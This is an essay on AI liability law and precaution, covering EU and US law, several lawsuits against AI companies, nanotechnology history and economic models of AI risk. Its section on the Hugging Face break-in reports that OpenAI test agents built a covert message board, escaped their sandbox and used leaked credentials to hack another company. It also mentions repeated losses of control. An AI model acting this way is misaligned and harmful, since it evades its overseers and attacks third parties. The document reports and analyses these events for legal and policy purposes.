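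The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people who sue for negligence. It would have given them access to evidence about high-risk systems and let courts presume in some cases that a developer's fault had caused the harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. Such claims therefore still depend on each country's law.

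American courts have yet to settle whether an AI model is a product. Van der Merwe and colleagues found in 2024 that software was usually not considered a product unless it was part of a physical one. The parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who killed himself, are testing this in a suit against OpenAI. They allege both strict liability and negligence for defective design and failure to warn, according to MLex's summary of the case, *Artificial Intelligence*. A win would help other families, but might do less for the victims of a catastrophe. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms because "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability seems unfair.

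### Federal law

No American federal statute sets a safety standard for frontier models. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) reports that a comprehensive AI bill was before Congress in mid-November but had not passed, despite support from OpenAI and Anthropic. An executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an order can't repeal those laws.

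The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers or treat them unfairly. In October it reportedly demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). It could punish a company for misleading people about its safeguards, but it has no general power to license models.

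| Law | Standard | Who enforces it | Maximum payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Disclosure, and keeping published promises | California's attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same | New York's attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act | Assessing and reducing systemic risk | European Commission | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is larger |
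| EU Product Liability Directive | Strict liability for defects | Injured people | The full damage |
| American negligence law | Reasonable care | Injured people | The full damage, plus punitive damages in bad cases |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) gives the fullest account of the legal claims. The complaint it describes is based largely on OpenAI's technical report and an investigation by METR.

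OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of an internal research model without the filters that block dangerous cyber activity in its public products. The agents were meant to have access only to an internal copy of a software tool called Artifactory, not to the internet. They turned Artifactory into a hidden message board, used a flaw in it to get online by 26 May, and took control of the copy on 26 June. OpenAI shut down the compromised copy on 5 July but resumed the tests two days later, and the agents soon built another message board.

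On 10 and 11 July, the agents used leaked credentials and a malicious dataset to get into Hugging Face's servers. In under 13 hours they went from running code in one small part of the system to controlling several clusters of machines. About 1,200 agents used the message board and roughly 700 joined the attack, taking about 17,600 hostile actions over two and a half days, according to the allegations summarised in Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026).

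It is unclear whether this was a "critical safety incident" under SB 53. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, but the allegations concern computers and data. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The hidden message board might qualify, since OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, not whether they would deceive it. OpenAI could argue that an attack on one company was far from a catastrophe.

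The EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about agents that hacked outside organisations. Bot Mutiny notes that legal experts dispute whether the Act applies. The Act generally excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, but under the Commission's guidance, the duties for systemic risk cover a model's whole life, including its development. If the exclusion applies, the Act will not cover a dangerous model during pre-release tests, when it might first escape.

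### The LASST suit

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, sued OpenAI on 29 September, arguing that the company "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, had not sued by late September.

LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law, which forbids knowingly accessing a computer, or causing someone else to access it, without permission. That law gives the right to sue to the owner of a hacked computer, so LASST sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets plaintiffs challenge business practices that break other laws. LASST must also show that it lost money or property. It says its staff spent dozens of hours briefing regulators and the public about the attack instead of doing other work. California's Supreme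 Court accepted a similar argument from a medical association in 2023, provided that the time was not spent preparing the lawsuit.

OpenAI can't defend itself by saying that the agents acted on their own. California Civil Code section 1714.46, in force since January, rules out that defence for anyone who developed, modified or used the AI.

LASST still has to prove that OpenAI acted "knowingly". Its best evidence may be that OpenAI shut down the compromised tool on 5 July and restarted the tests on 7 July, which suggests that someone knew the containment had failed, though they may not have known that the agents would attack another company. LASST also cites METR's finding that some agents recognised in their reasoning that their conduct was "out of scope and unethical". A company can be responsible for what its employees know, but courts have hardly begun to consider whether this extends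 to what its AI agents know.

LASST wants an injunction, a court order that would forbid OpenAI from accessing computers without authorisation, directly or through its agents. The order would largely repeat existing law, but a judge could punish OpenAI for disobeying it without a new lawsuit. LASST also asks for legal fees but no damages. OpenAI called the attack a serious incident and the suit "completely without merit", according to Bot Mutiny.

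### California's public nuisance claim

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. It alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company learned of the July attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

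As part of the unfair competition claim, Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying it tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight. Headwaters Wire reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI also failed to set up the continuous monitoring that its own safety framework called for. Unlike LASST, the state doesn't have to show that it lost anything itself.

A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, such as public health or the use of a road. In 2017 a California appeals court ruled under this law that three companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing its dangers should pay to remove the hazard. The money was meant to protect children who had not yet been poisoned. The paint was already on the walls, but Bonta has to show that OpenAI's testing is a continuing danger and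 that it threatens the public as well as Hugging Face.

A company that didn't intend the interference is generally responsible for a nuisance only if it was careless or reckless, or if the activity was abnormally dangerous, which California courts call "ultrahazardous". A company can be liable for an ultrahazardous activity even if it was careful, but Bonta may not need to rely on that rule because the complaint alleges carelessness. It describes the attack as "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, in an environment with known weaknesses and without proper oversight. Barmann reports that Bonta summed up the law at a press conference as "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards".

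OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. This is a weak defence to a claim of carelessness, because a whole industry can be careless, as the tug owners were in *The T.J. Hooper*. OpenAI has a better argument about the missing filters, because a company can't measure a model's full hacking ability if a filter keeps stopping it. But testing without filters makes containment and monitoring more important, and LASST says the agents had been online for about six weeks before the attack.

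California is seeking an injunction, an order to remove the danger, the surrender of profits, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. The total penalty depends on what counts as a violation. If each loss of control counts, 80 of them would bring the combined penalties for both entities to $400,000. If each hostile action against Hugging Face counts, the total would be $88 million. If each person OpenAI misled counts, a million people would bring the total to $5 billion. The penalties would punish OpenAI for past conduct and would not compensate Hugging Face.

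The lawsuit could also produce evidence, because the state can ask a judge to order OpenAI to hand over documents and can question its staff under oath. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office.

### Asking a court to stop the next model

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June. He is seeking money and court orders under the state's law on deceptive and unfair trade practices. On 28 September, he asked a court in Highlands County for a temporary order, as WLRN's *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development* (2026) reported. According to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*, the order would stop OpenAI from developing models without safeguards overseen by a third party, and from offering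 ChatGPT to minors.

Accounts of OpenAI's response differ. According to Bot Mutiny, a spokesperson told Reuters that the company had paused training its most capable models after Florida's filing and would not resume until it had added safeguards. California alleges that OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September, three days before Florida asked for the order, and ended it on 1 October.

Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October. Their suits resemble the recently settled claims against Meta over teenagers' use of social media, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

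On 12 November, four advocacy groups went further than Florida and asked a San Francisco court to stop five companies from developing more advanced models (ABC News, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI filed the *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI unit. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, is one of the lawyers in the case.

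According to Bot Mutiny, the groups argue that five practices are unlawful: letting AI systems improve themselves, developing AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence, and releasing systems that pose catastrophic risks, hack other people's computers or can escape control. They also argue that the companies' conduct is a public nuisance.

Hacking plainly breaks an existing law, but no statute forbids a company from building a very intelligent system. The companies can also point out that California's legislature considered catastrophic risk in SB 53 and chose to require disclosure. This doesn't settle the case, because the legislature didn't expressly permit everything it left unregulated. But for most of the five practices, the groups will probably have to rely on nuisance law or persuade a judge that the practices are unfair even if legal.

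Plaintiffs who sue for nuisance have to persuade a court to act before the harm happens. American courts have usually stopped a future nuisance only when the harm was highly probable. If that means more likely than not, even a 25% chance of catastrophe would not be enough. Some judges have thought courts should require a lower probability when the possible harm is more severe. Justice Ryan took this view in a concurrence in 1981, when the Supreme Court of Illinois ordered a company to close a chemical waste site at Wilsonville and remove the waste, although no disaster had occurred. His approach applies the logic of the Hand formula to injunctions. Under it, a 1% chance of a million deaths could be enough, although the judge would still have to weigh the treatments and other benefits that a halt would delay.

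The groups rely heavily on warnings from the companies' own leaders. They quote Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", to which he added that there would be great companies in the meantime. Such statements help to show that a catastrophe is foreseeable, but they are weak evidence of how likely one is. Anthropic's 10 November filing to sell shares to the public is more useful. According to the groups, Anthropic acknowledged in it that a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover. This helps to show that paying damages afterwards would be inadequate, which courts normally require before they grant an injunction.

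The groups also describe harm that has already occurred, such as AI agents getting into an Australian government health database and sending a false report to the Philadelphia police. These incidents are good evidence that companies sometimes lose control of their models, and may justify an order about testing and monitoring. They are much weaker support for stopping development altogether, because none came close to causing mass harm.

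| Suit | Main legal theory | What the plaintiff wants |
|---|---|---|
| Raine family v. OpenAI | Defective product, negligence | Compensation for a death |
| Florida v. OpenAI and Altman | Deceptive and unfair practices | Money, and no new models without outside oversight |
| LASST v. OpenAI | Unfair competition, based on hacking law | An order against further hacking |
| Four groups v. five companies | Unfair competition, public nuisance | A halt to more advanced models |
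| California v. OpenAI | Unfair competition, public nuisance | Penalties, surrendered profits and safer testing |

A separate lawsuit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI unit of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, Bot Mutiny reports. Competition law restricts agreements between rivals, so companies could be sued for pausing together, which Seumas Miller's argument about joint responsibility might require. A court order or legislation would avoid most of that difficulty, because each company would be obeying the law instead of making a deal with its competitors.

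By 13 November, the companies had not filed a response to the four groups' suit, and no court had ruled on the groups' request or Florida's. Meta declined to comment, and the other companies did not immediately respond to Reuters.

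## Have past precautions been too strict or too weak?

Campaigners tried to stop much of nanotechnology more than twenty years ago, long before advocacy groups asked a San Francisco court to halt more advanced AI models. Enough time has passed to compare some of the nanotechnology campaigners' fears with what happened.

### Self-copying machines

Eric Drexler warned in 1986 that tough artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days", in a passage that Freitas and Merkle's *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004) reprints. Drexler called this danger "grey goo". In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, extended the warning to genetic engineering and robots. He feared that engineered plagues, tiny machines and intelligent robots, unlike guns, might copy themselves. He called for "relinquishment", which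 meant giving up the most dangerous technologies and the research that leads to them.

In 2003 the ETC Group, a Canadian campaign organisation, demanded a moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials. *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* (Hughes, 2007) describes the demand more broadly, as a moratorium on all nanotechnology research until every safety issue had been investigated. Hughes took the dangers seriously but thought bans would fail, because governments want the benefits and some would cheat. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 treaty against such weapons. A full ban would also stop honest countries from developing defences.

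Some developers had meanwhile tried to reduce the danger through design. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, discussed safeguards throughout the 1990s, and *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* dates its formal guidelines to 1999–2000. Engineers proposed machines that would need a particular resource to work, or could make only a limited number of copies. Robert Freitas estimated in 2000 that unchecked replicators could consume all living matter in about a week, but argued that they would probably run out of resources, overheat or grow slowly enough for people to respond.

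The British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to investigate nanotechnology. Their 2004 report found no evidence that anyone could build self-copying machines in the foreseeable future, and no case for a general moratorium. The two academies were more worried about loose nanoparticles and nanotubes, and recommended keeping them out of the environment as far as possible until scientists knew more.

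That June, Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that nanotechnology didn't need self-copying machines. A small, stationary factory that relied on outside supplies would be simpler and more efficient. They also doubted that a replicator could feed on everything, since, as the University of Toronto Magazine put it, a dandelion and a lion are made of very different chemicals. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) called grey goo "an obsolete distraction" and complained that talk of runaway machines had drawn attention away from serious issues. But he also said that advanced nanotechnology raised serious concerns, and an Australian newspaper quoted him as more worried about powerful weapons that don't copy themselves.

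### Nanotubes that resemble asbestos

The danger scientists could study was much more ordinary. Carbon nanotubes are tiny cylinders of carbon that strengthen materials and conduct electricity. Some are long, thin and stiff, like asbestos fibres. In 2008 Craig Poland and colleagues injected several kinds into the abdomens of mice. Within a week, the long ones had caused inflammation and lesions like those from long asbestos fibres, while short or tangled ones had not.

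The experiment bypassed the lungs, so it didn't establish that people who breathe in nanotubes would get the same disease, and it was too short to detect cancer. But it identified a plausible mechanism and the property to avoid. In 2014 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified one type of long nanotube as possibly carcinogenic to humans but could not classify the others.

Rules for nanomaterials came slowly. In 2008 American regulators said that companies might have to notify them before making carbon nanotubes, and in 2013 the US workplace health institute recommended an exposure limit of one microgram per cubic metre of air. Since 2013 the European Union has required cosmetics companies to notify officials about most nanomaterials and label them. Its general chemicals law had no specific requirements for nanomaterials until 2020, sixteen years after the British report called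 for such controls. Sandler (2009) noted in *Nanotechnology* that the American government had supported substantial work on health and safety, but that independent reviewers were seriously concerned that it was not organised or robust enough.

Precaution over nanotubes looks late rather than excessive. Nobody has reported an epidemic of nanotube disease, but that is only mildly reassuring, because asbestos cancers usually appear decades after exposure. Even so, a moratorium on every new nanomaterial would have been too broad, because it would have stopped harmless products along with dangerous ones. Manufacturers can often reduce the danger by using shorter or more flexible tubes.

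### Why grey goo never came

If a feared disaster has not happened, it may have been impossible, it may still be a long way off, or people may have prevented it. The fear was entirely wrong only in the first case.

Grey goo was probably a long way off, though neither Freitas nor Drexler had shown it to be impossible. In 2007 Hughes reported estimates that a programmable replicator was several decades away. The Foresight guidelines may have influenced how engineers thought, but they can't have prevented an accident, because nobody knew how to build the machines.

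The case therefore gives little support to people who want to dismiss warnings about AI or engineered viruses, because both already exist in laboratories. It also gives Joy little support, because governments never adopted relinquishment, so nobody can say what would have been lost or whether it would have worked. The clearest lesson is that developers should address present hazards first. In 2004, a company making nanotubes owed its workers good masks and toxicity tests, whatever its managers thought about self-copying machines.

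### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The history of one technology can't show whether governments are usually too cautious. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner (2013) collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. They found the cases by searching the literature and interviewing experts from industry, universities and campaign groups, then checked each against scientific reviews, starting with those from international bodies.

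A case counted as a false alarm if a government had acted against a suspected danger and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", defined as 67% or more, that the danger did not exist. Only four cases qualified.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Damage to the ozone layer |
| The evidence was unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| There was an alarm but no regulation | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
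| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| It was a false alarm | 4 | Swine flu |

Of the four false alarms, swine flu is the most relevant to mass harm. The other three were saccharin, food irradiation and a maize disease. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at an American army base fell ill with a new flu virus that resembled the one from 1918, and one of them died. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people were vaccinated, but the epidemic never came. By mid-December, officials had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. The disease was more common among vaccinated people, and the government stopped the programme.

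The decision was more reasonable than the result suggests. The fairly mild flu pandemic of 1968 had cost the United States $3.9 billion, so spending $135 million on vaccination was worthwhile if it had more than about a 3.5% chance of preventing a similar loss. The weaker part of the decision was to start vaccinating before a second outbreak. One adviser suggested stockpiling the vaccine, but the officials in charge feared that distribution would then take too long.

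Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is no reason to avoid warranted precautions. They add that missed dangers are far more common than false alarms, and that regulators can correct an excessive rule quickly. Their own cases cast some doubt on the claim about quick correction, since American regulators withdrew permission for irradiated bacon in 1968 and did not approve irradiated spices until 1983.

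In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) disputed the count in an earlier version of the study, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). Cox argued that it labelled many highly uncertain risks as "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm, for example by treating some ambiguous statistical associations as proof of cause and some deliberately cautious official assumptions as true values. Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might classify the cases differently, and they published their classifications so that others could check them.

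The definition also makes false alarms hard to find. The study doesn't count the 32 unsettled cases as false alarms, although some of those dangers may not exist. Among the 32 cases it treated as settled, 28 were real dangers and four, or one in eight, were false alarms. The study also leaves out scares that did damage without any regulation. For example, vaccination rates in Britain fell after claims linking the MMR vaccine to autism, even though health officials kept recommending the vaccine.

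A bigger problem is how the study selected its examples. It began with ones that critics of regulation had chosen, mostly from a few books, so it tests those critics' claims but can't be used to estimate what share of all precautions are mistaken. That would require a representative sample, including rules that stopped companies from ever developing a useful drug. A rule can also be too strict when the danger is real, because the rule may do more harm than it prevents. The study is good evidence that critics have often exaggerated, but it doesn't establish that regulators rarely exaggerate dangers.

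### When caution kills

A precaution can cause deaths by taking away something useful, which is one of Sunstein's objections to strict precautionary principles. The best-documented cases differ in how far caution was to blame for the deaths.

In the early 1980s, American families sued the makers of a vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, claiming that it had damaged their children's brains. The Supreme Court described the result in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011). Families filed nine such lawsuits between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers withdrew, and the third estimated its potential liability at 200 times its yearly sales of the vaccine. When that company had production problems in 1984, the vaccine ran short.

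Congress responded in 1986 with a compensation fund, financed by a tax on each vaccine dose. Families can claim from it without proving that anyone was careless, and manufacturers face much less risk from lawsuits. The episode supports Ramakrishnan's worry that liability can remove useful products, but it also shows that victims can be compensated while the product stays on sale, if everyone who benefits shares the cost instead of one company bearing it.

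Golden rice is a harder case. Scientists engineered it to provide vitamin A, because vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills many children in poor countries. In 2014 the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that India had lost at least 1.4 million years of life over the previous decade because the rice was delayed. They blamed the delay on opposition to genetically modified crops. Glenn Stone and Dominic Glover replied in 2016 that the rice had not been ready, partly because breeders were struggling to get good yields from local varieties. Regulation may well have slowed that work too, but only part of the estimated loss was due to caution.

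The evidence is stronger for Germany's nuclear phase-out, because the government itself ordered reactors to close after the Fukushima accident in 2011. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that coal had replaced much of the lost electricity, and that the extra air pollution was killing about 1,100 people a year. If ten reactors would otherwise have kept running, each with the worldwide record of one wrecked core per 4,000 reactor-years, they would have had one such accident every 400 years on average. For the closures to save as many lives as the extra coal pollution took, each accident would have had to kill 440,000 people. A United Nations-backed forum projected about 4,000 eventual deaths among the people most exposed to radiation from Chernobyl.

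In the United States, caution is a weaker explanation for the decline of nuclear power. Hansen and Tickner point out that by September 1974, more than four years before the accident at Three Mile Island, utilities had already delayed 57 of 191 planned reactors. Fourteen months later they had delayed 122 and cancelled nine. High interest rates and slower growth in electricity demand were important reasons.

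In both Germany and India, the people who died were hard to identify. A reactor accident has known victims, whereas nobody can say which deaths from lung disease were due to closing a reactor. Officials who worry about blame therefore have a reason to be too cautious about new technologies and too relaxed about old ones that cause harm gradually.

### Growth against extinction

AI could make delay much more expensive, if it brought rapid growth or new medicines. The economist Charles Jones built a simple model of the choice. In it, Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, assumes that advanced AI raises consumption per person by g a year but carries a yearly chance δ of killing everyone. Society should keep using it as long as

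δ × v ≤ g,

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6.

Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year. If the chance of extinction is 1% a year, another year of AI brings an expected loss of 6% and a gain of 10%, so society should continue. If the chance is 2%, the expected loss is 12% and society should stop at once. Jones describes these two risk figures as "completely made up", but the difference of one percentage point between them reverses the decision.

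As people get richer, v rises, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money. Society should stop once v reaches 10. How soon this happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. The table uses a risk of 1% a year.

| γ | Years of using AI | Consumption multiplied by | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
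| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

Economists often use a γ of 2 or more. People with such preferences would accept very little risk to get richer, because luxuries beyond the first few hardly improve their lives.

Better health changes the result. In a second version, society takes a single gamble when it adopts AI, and each figure below is the highest chance of extinction worth accepting.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
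|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

For someone whose risk aversion (γ) is 3, even infinite wealth justifies at most a 2.6% risk of extinction, but halving the death rate justifies about ten times that risk. This is because longer lives and extinction both concern survival, so extra years don't lose their value the way extra luxuries do. Without the health benefits, the choice depends on whose forecast is right. In the 2022 tournament, specialists put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, which is too high for this person, while superforecasters put it at 0.38%, which is acceptable.

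Jones names two of the model's main weaknesses. It leaves out spending on safety, which might make it best to wait until the risk had fallen. It also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, although many people think extinction is worse. Another weakness is that the high cut-offs depend on the assumption that people can get the new medicines only by accepting the dangerous AI. If a safer drug-design system could provide half of them, the case for the gamble would be much weaker.

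Houlden's 2024 essay, also titled *The AI Dilemma*, adds the option of pausing to Jones's model. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code, and the corrected results support pausing in some cases. Results from such models can thus depend on programming as well as on values.

Even people who think AI is worth the risk should want to reduce that risk. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, compares AI with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of its economic output to reduce a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the country's yearly output per head. Jones finds that spending at least 1% of output a year on reducing AI risk is justified in most of the scenarios considered, even if the welfare of future generations is ignored.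 For the United States, that is roughly $300 billion a year. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) similarly finds that a planner would give up a substantial share of consumption to avoid even risks that seem negligible, especially if the planner is patient and AI brings fast growth.

Jones's cut-offs are for a planner who acts on behalf of everyone. They don't justify a company taking the same risk with other people's lives. They also obscure disagreement about how much risk to accept. Jones finds that poor people, who gain more from extra consumption, would accept a higher risk than rich people.

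### Waiting for superintelligence

Nick Bostrom, who did much to popularise the idea that AI might destroy humanity, has now set out the case against a long delay. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day. If superintelligence went well, Bostrom assumes, medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, with a life expectancy of about 1,400 years instead of another 40. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, launching it raises life expectancy whenever

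(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%.

That figure comes from comparing an immediate launch with never launching. A more realistic choice is how long to wait while researchers make the system safer. In Bostrom's basic model, people should wait as long as another year reduces the risk of extinction by more than about 2.5 percentage points, which is the chance that a person dies during that year. The exact cut-off is slightly lower, because people who survive the year could still die in the launch. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is only about eight months. If it starts at 50%, the best delay is just over nine years, and the launch would still carry a risk of about 19%.

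The 2.5% figure assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live and are equally likely to die in any given year, whatever their age. But about 170,000 people die each day, which is about 0.8% of the world's population a year. Using 0.8% in Bostrom's equation raises the best delay in the first example from eight months to about eleven years. The true answer would be somewhat shorter, because people alive now will become more likely to die as they age, but the model probably still overstates the harm of short delays.

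Bostrom also considers people who care less about the distant future, or who dislike gambling with the years they already have. Both groups usually favour waiting longer, but rarely for decades. Old, sick and poor people should generally want an earlier launch than healthy and comfortable ones. In a more detailed version of his analysis, safety research progresses fastest once the finished system exists, because researchers can then test it. He advises moving quickly to that point and then pausing, often for months or a few years, before releasing the system.

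All of this counts only the interests of people now alive. The online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* says that a planned analysis of the risk to humanity's whole future "might never get done". Including that future would greatly change the answer. At the current death rate, about 62 million people would die during a year's delay. If 800 billion people could live later, as in the earlier example, a delay that cut the chance of extinction by one in 10,000 would save 80 million of their lives on average.

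Even if we count only people alive today, the simple sum would justify a launch that was certain to kill 96% of them, provided the rest lived for 1,400 years, because average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 56. Hardly anyone would think that acceptable. The mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's paper an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. The surgery comparison also leaves out consent, because patients choose an operation for themselves, whereas a company that launches superintelligence imposes the risk on everyone, including people who have refused it.

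Bostrom is more persuasive about how an AI pause could go wrong. If it came too early, people might be unwilling to pause again when it mattered. Research could move to military laboratories or to less careful countries. Better chips could accumulate during the pause and lead to a sudden jump in capabilities when it ended. A temporary ban could also become permanent. A leading company that used part of its lead to work on safety would avoid many of these problems, but Bostrom notes that current leads are only a few months. He says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

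These are reasons to design a pause carefully. They apply more to a ban without an end date than to required safety tests. They also don't justify launching a system whose risk nobody has measured, because Bostrom's calculation depends on knowing how fast that risk is falling.

### Protective technology first

Governments and developers can also change the order in which technologies arrive. In 2002, Bostrom proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, which he called differential technological development. Jones reached a related conclusion in a 2016 economics paper, which found that as people get richer and value their lives more, it may be best to redirect research towards technologies that save lives.

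Suppose a cheap method of making dangerous viruses will arrive in 2030, and a vaccine system that can stop them will arrive in 2034. If the chance of an attack is 0.5% a year during those four years, the total risk is about 2%. Delaying the method by two years would halve that risk, and so would speeding up the vaccines by two years, but only the delay would postpone any cures the method made possible.

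A protective technology can also replace the dangerous one. Drexler and Phoenix's fixed factory would do the work of self-copying machines without being able to spread. Similarly, researchers can sometimes use a disabled virus to answer a question without risking an epidemic. In AI, better ways of detecting hidden aims in a model would help every developer, including careless ones.

It is often hard to tell which technologies are protective, as the dispute over the bird flu experiments showed. A model that finds software flaws protects hospitals only if they can repair their systems before criminals attack. Safety research can also make AI more useful and so encourage companies to release it sooner. Developers who describe their work as defensive should therefore explain who will use it, how soon, and what an attacker could do with it in the meantime.

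Governments can strengthen defences without banning anything, by paying for vaccines, air filters and software repairs that the market undersupplies. They may still need to restrict a dangerous technology if the defence against it will take too long. A company also has some control over timing without government action. If its new AI model can break into hospital computers, it can give hospitals access first, help them repair the flaws, and delay the public release until they have finished.
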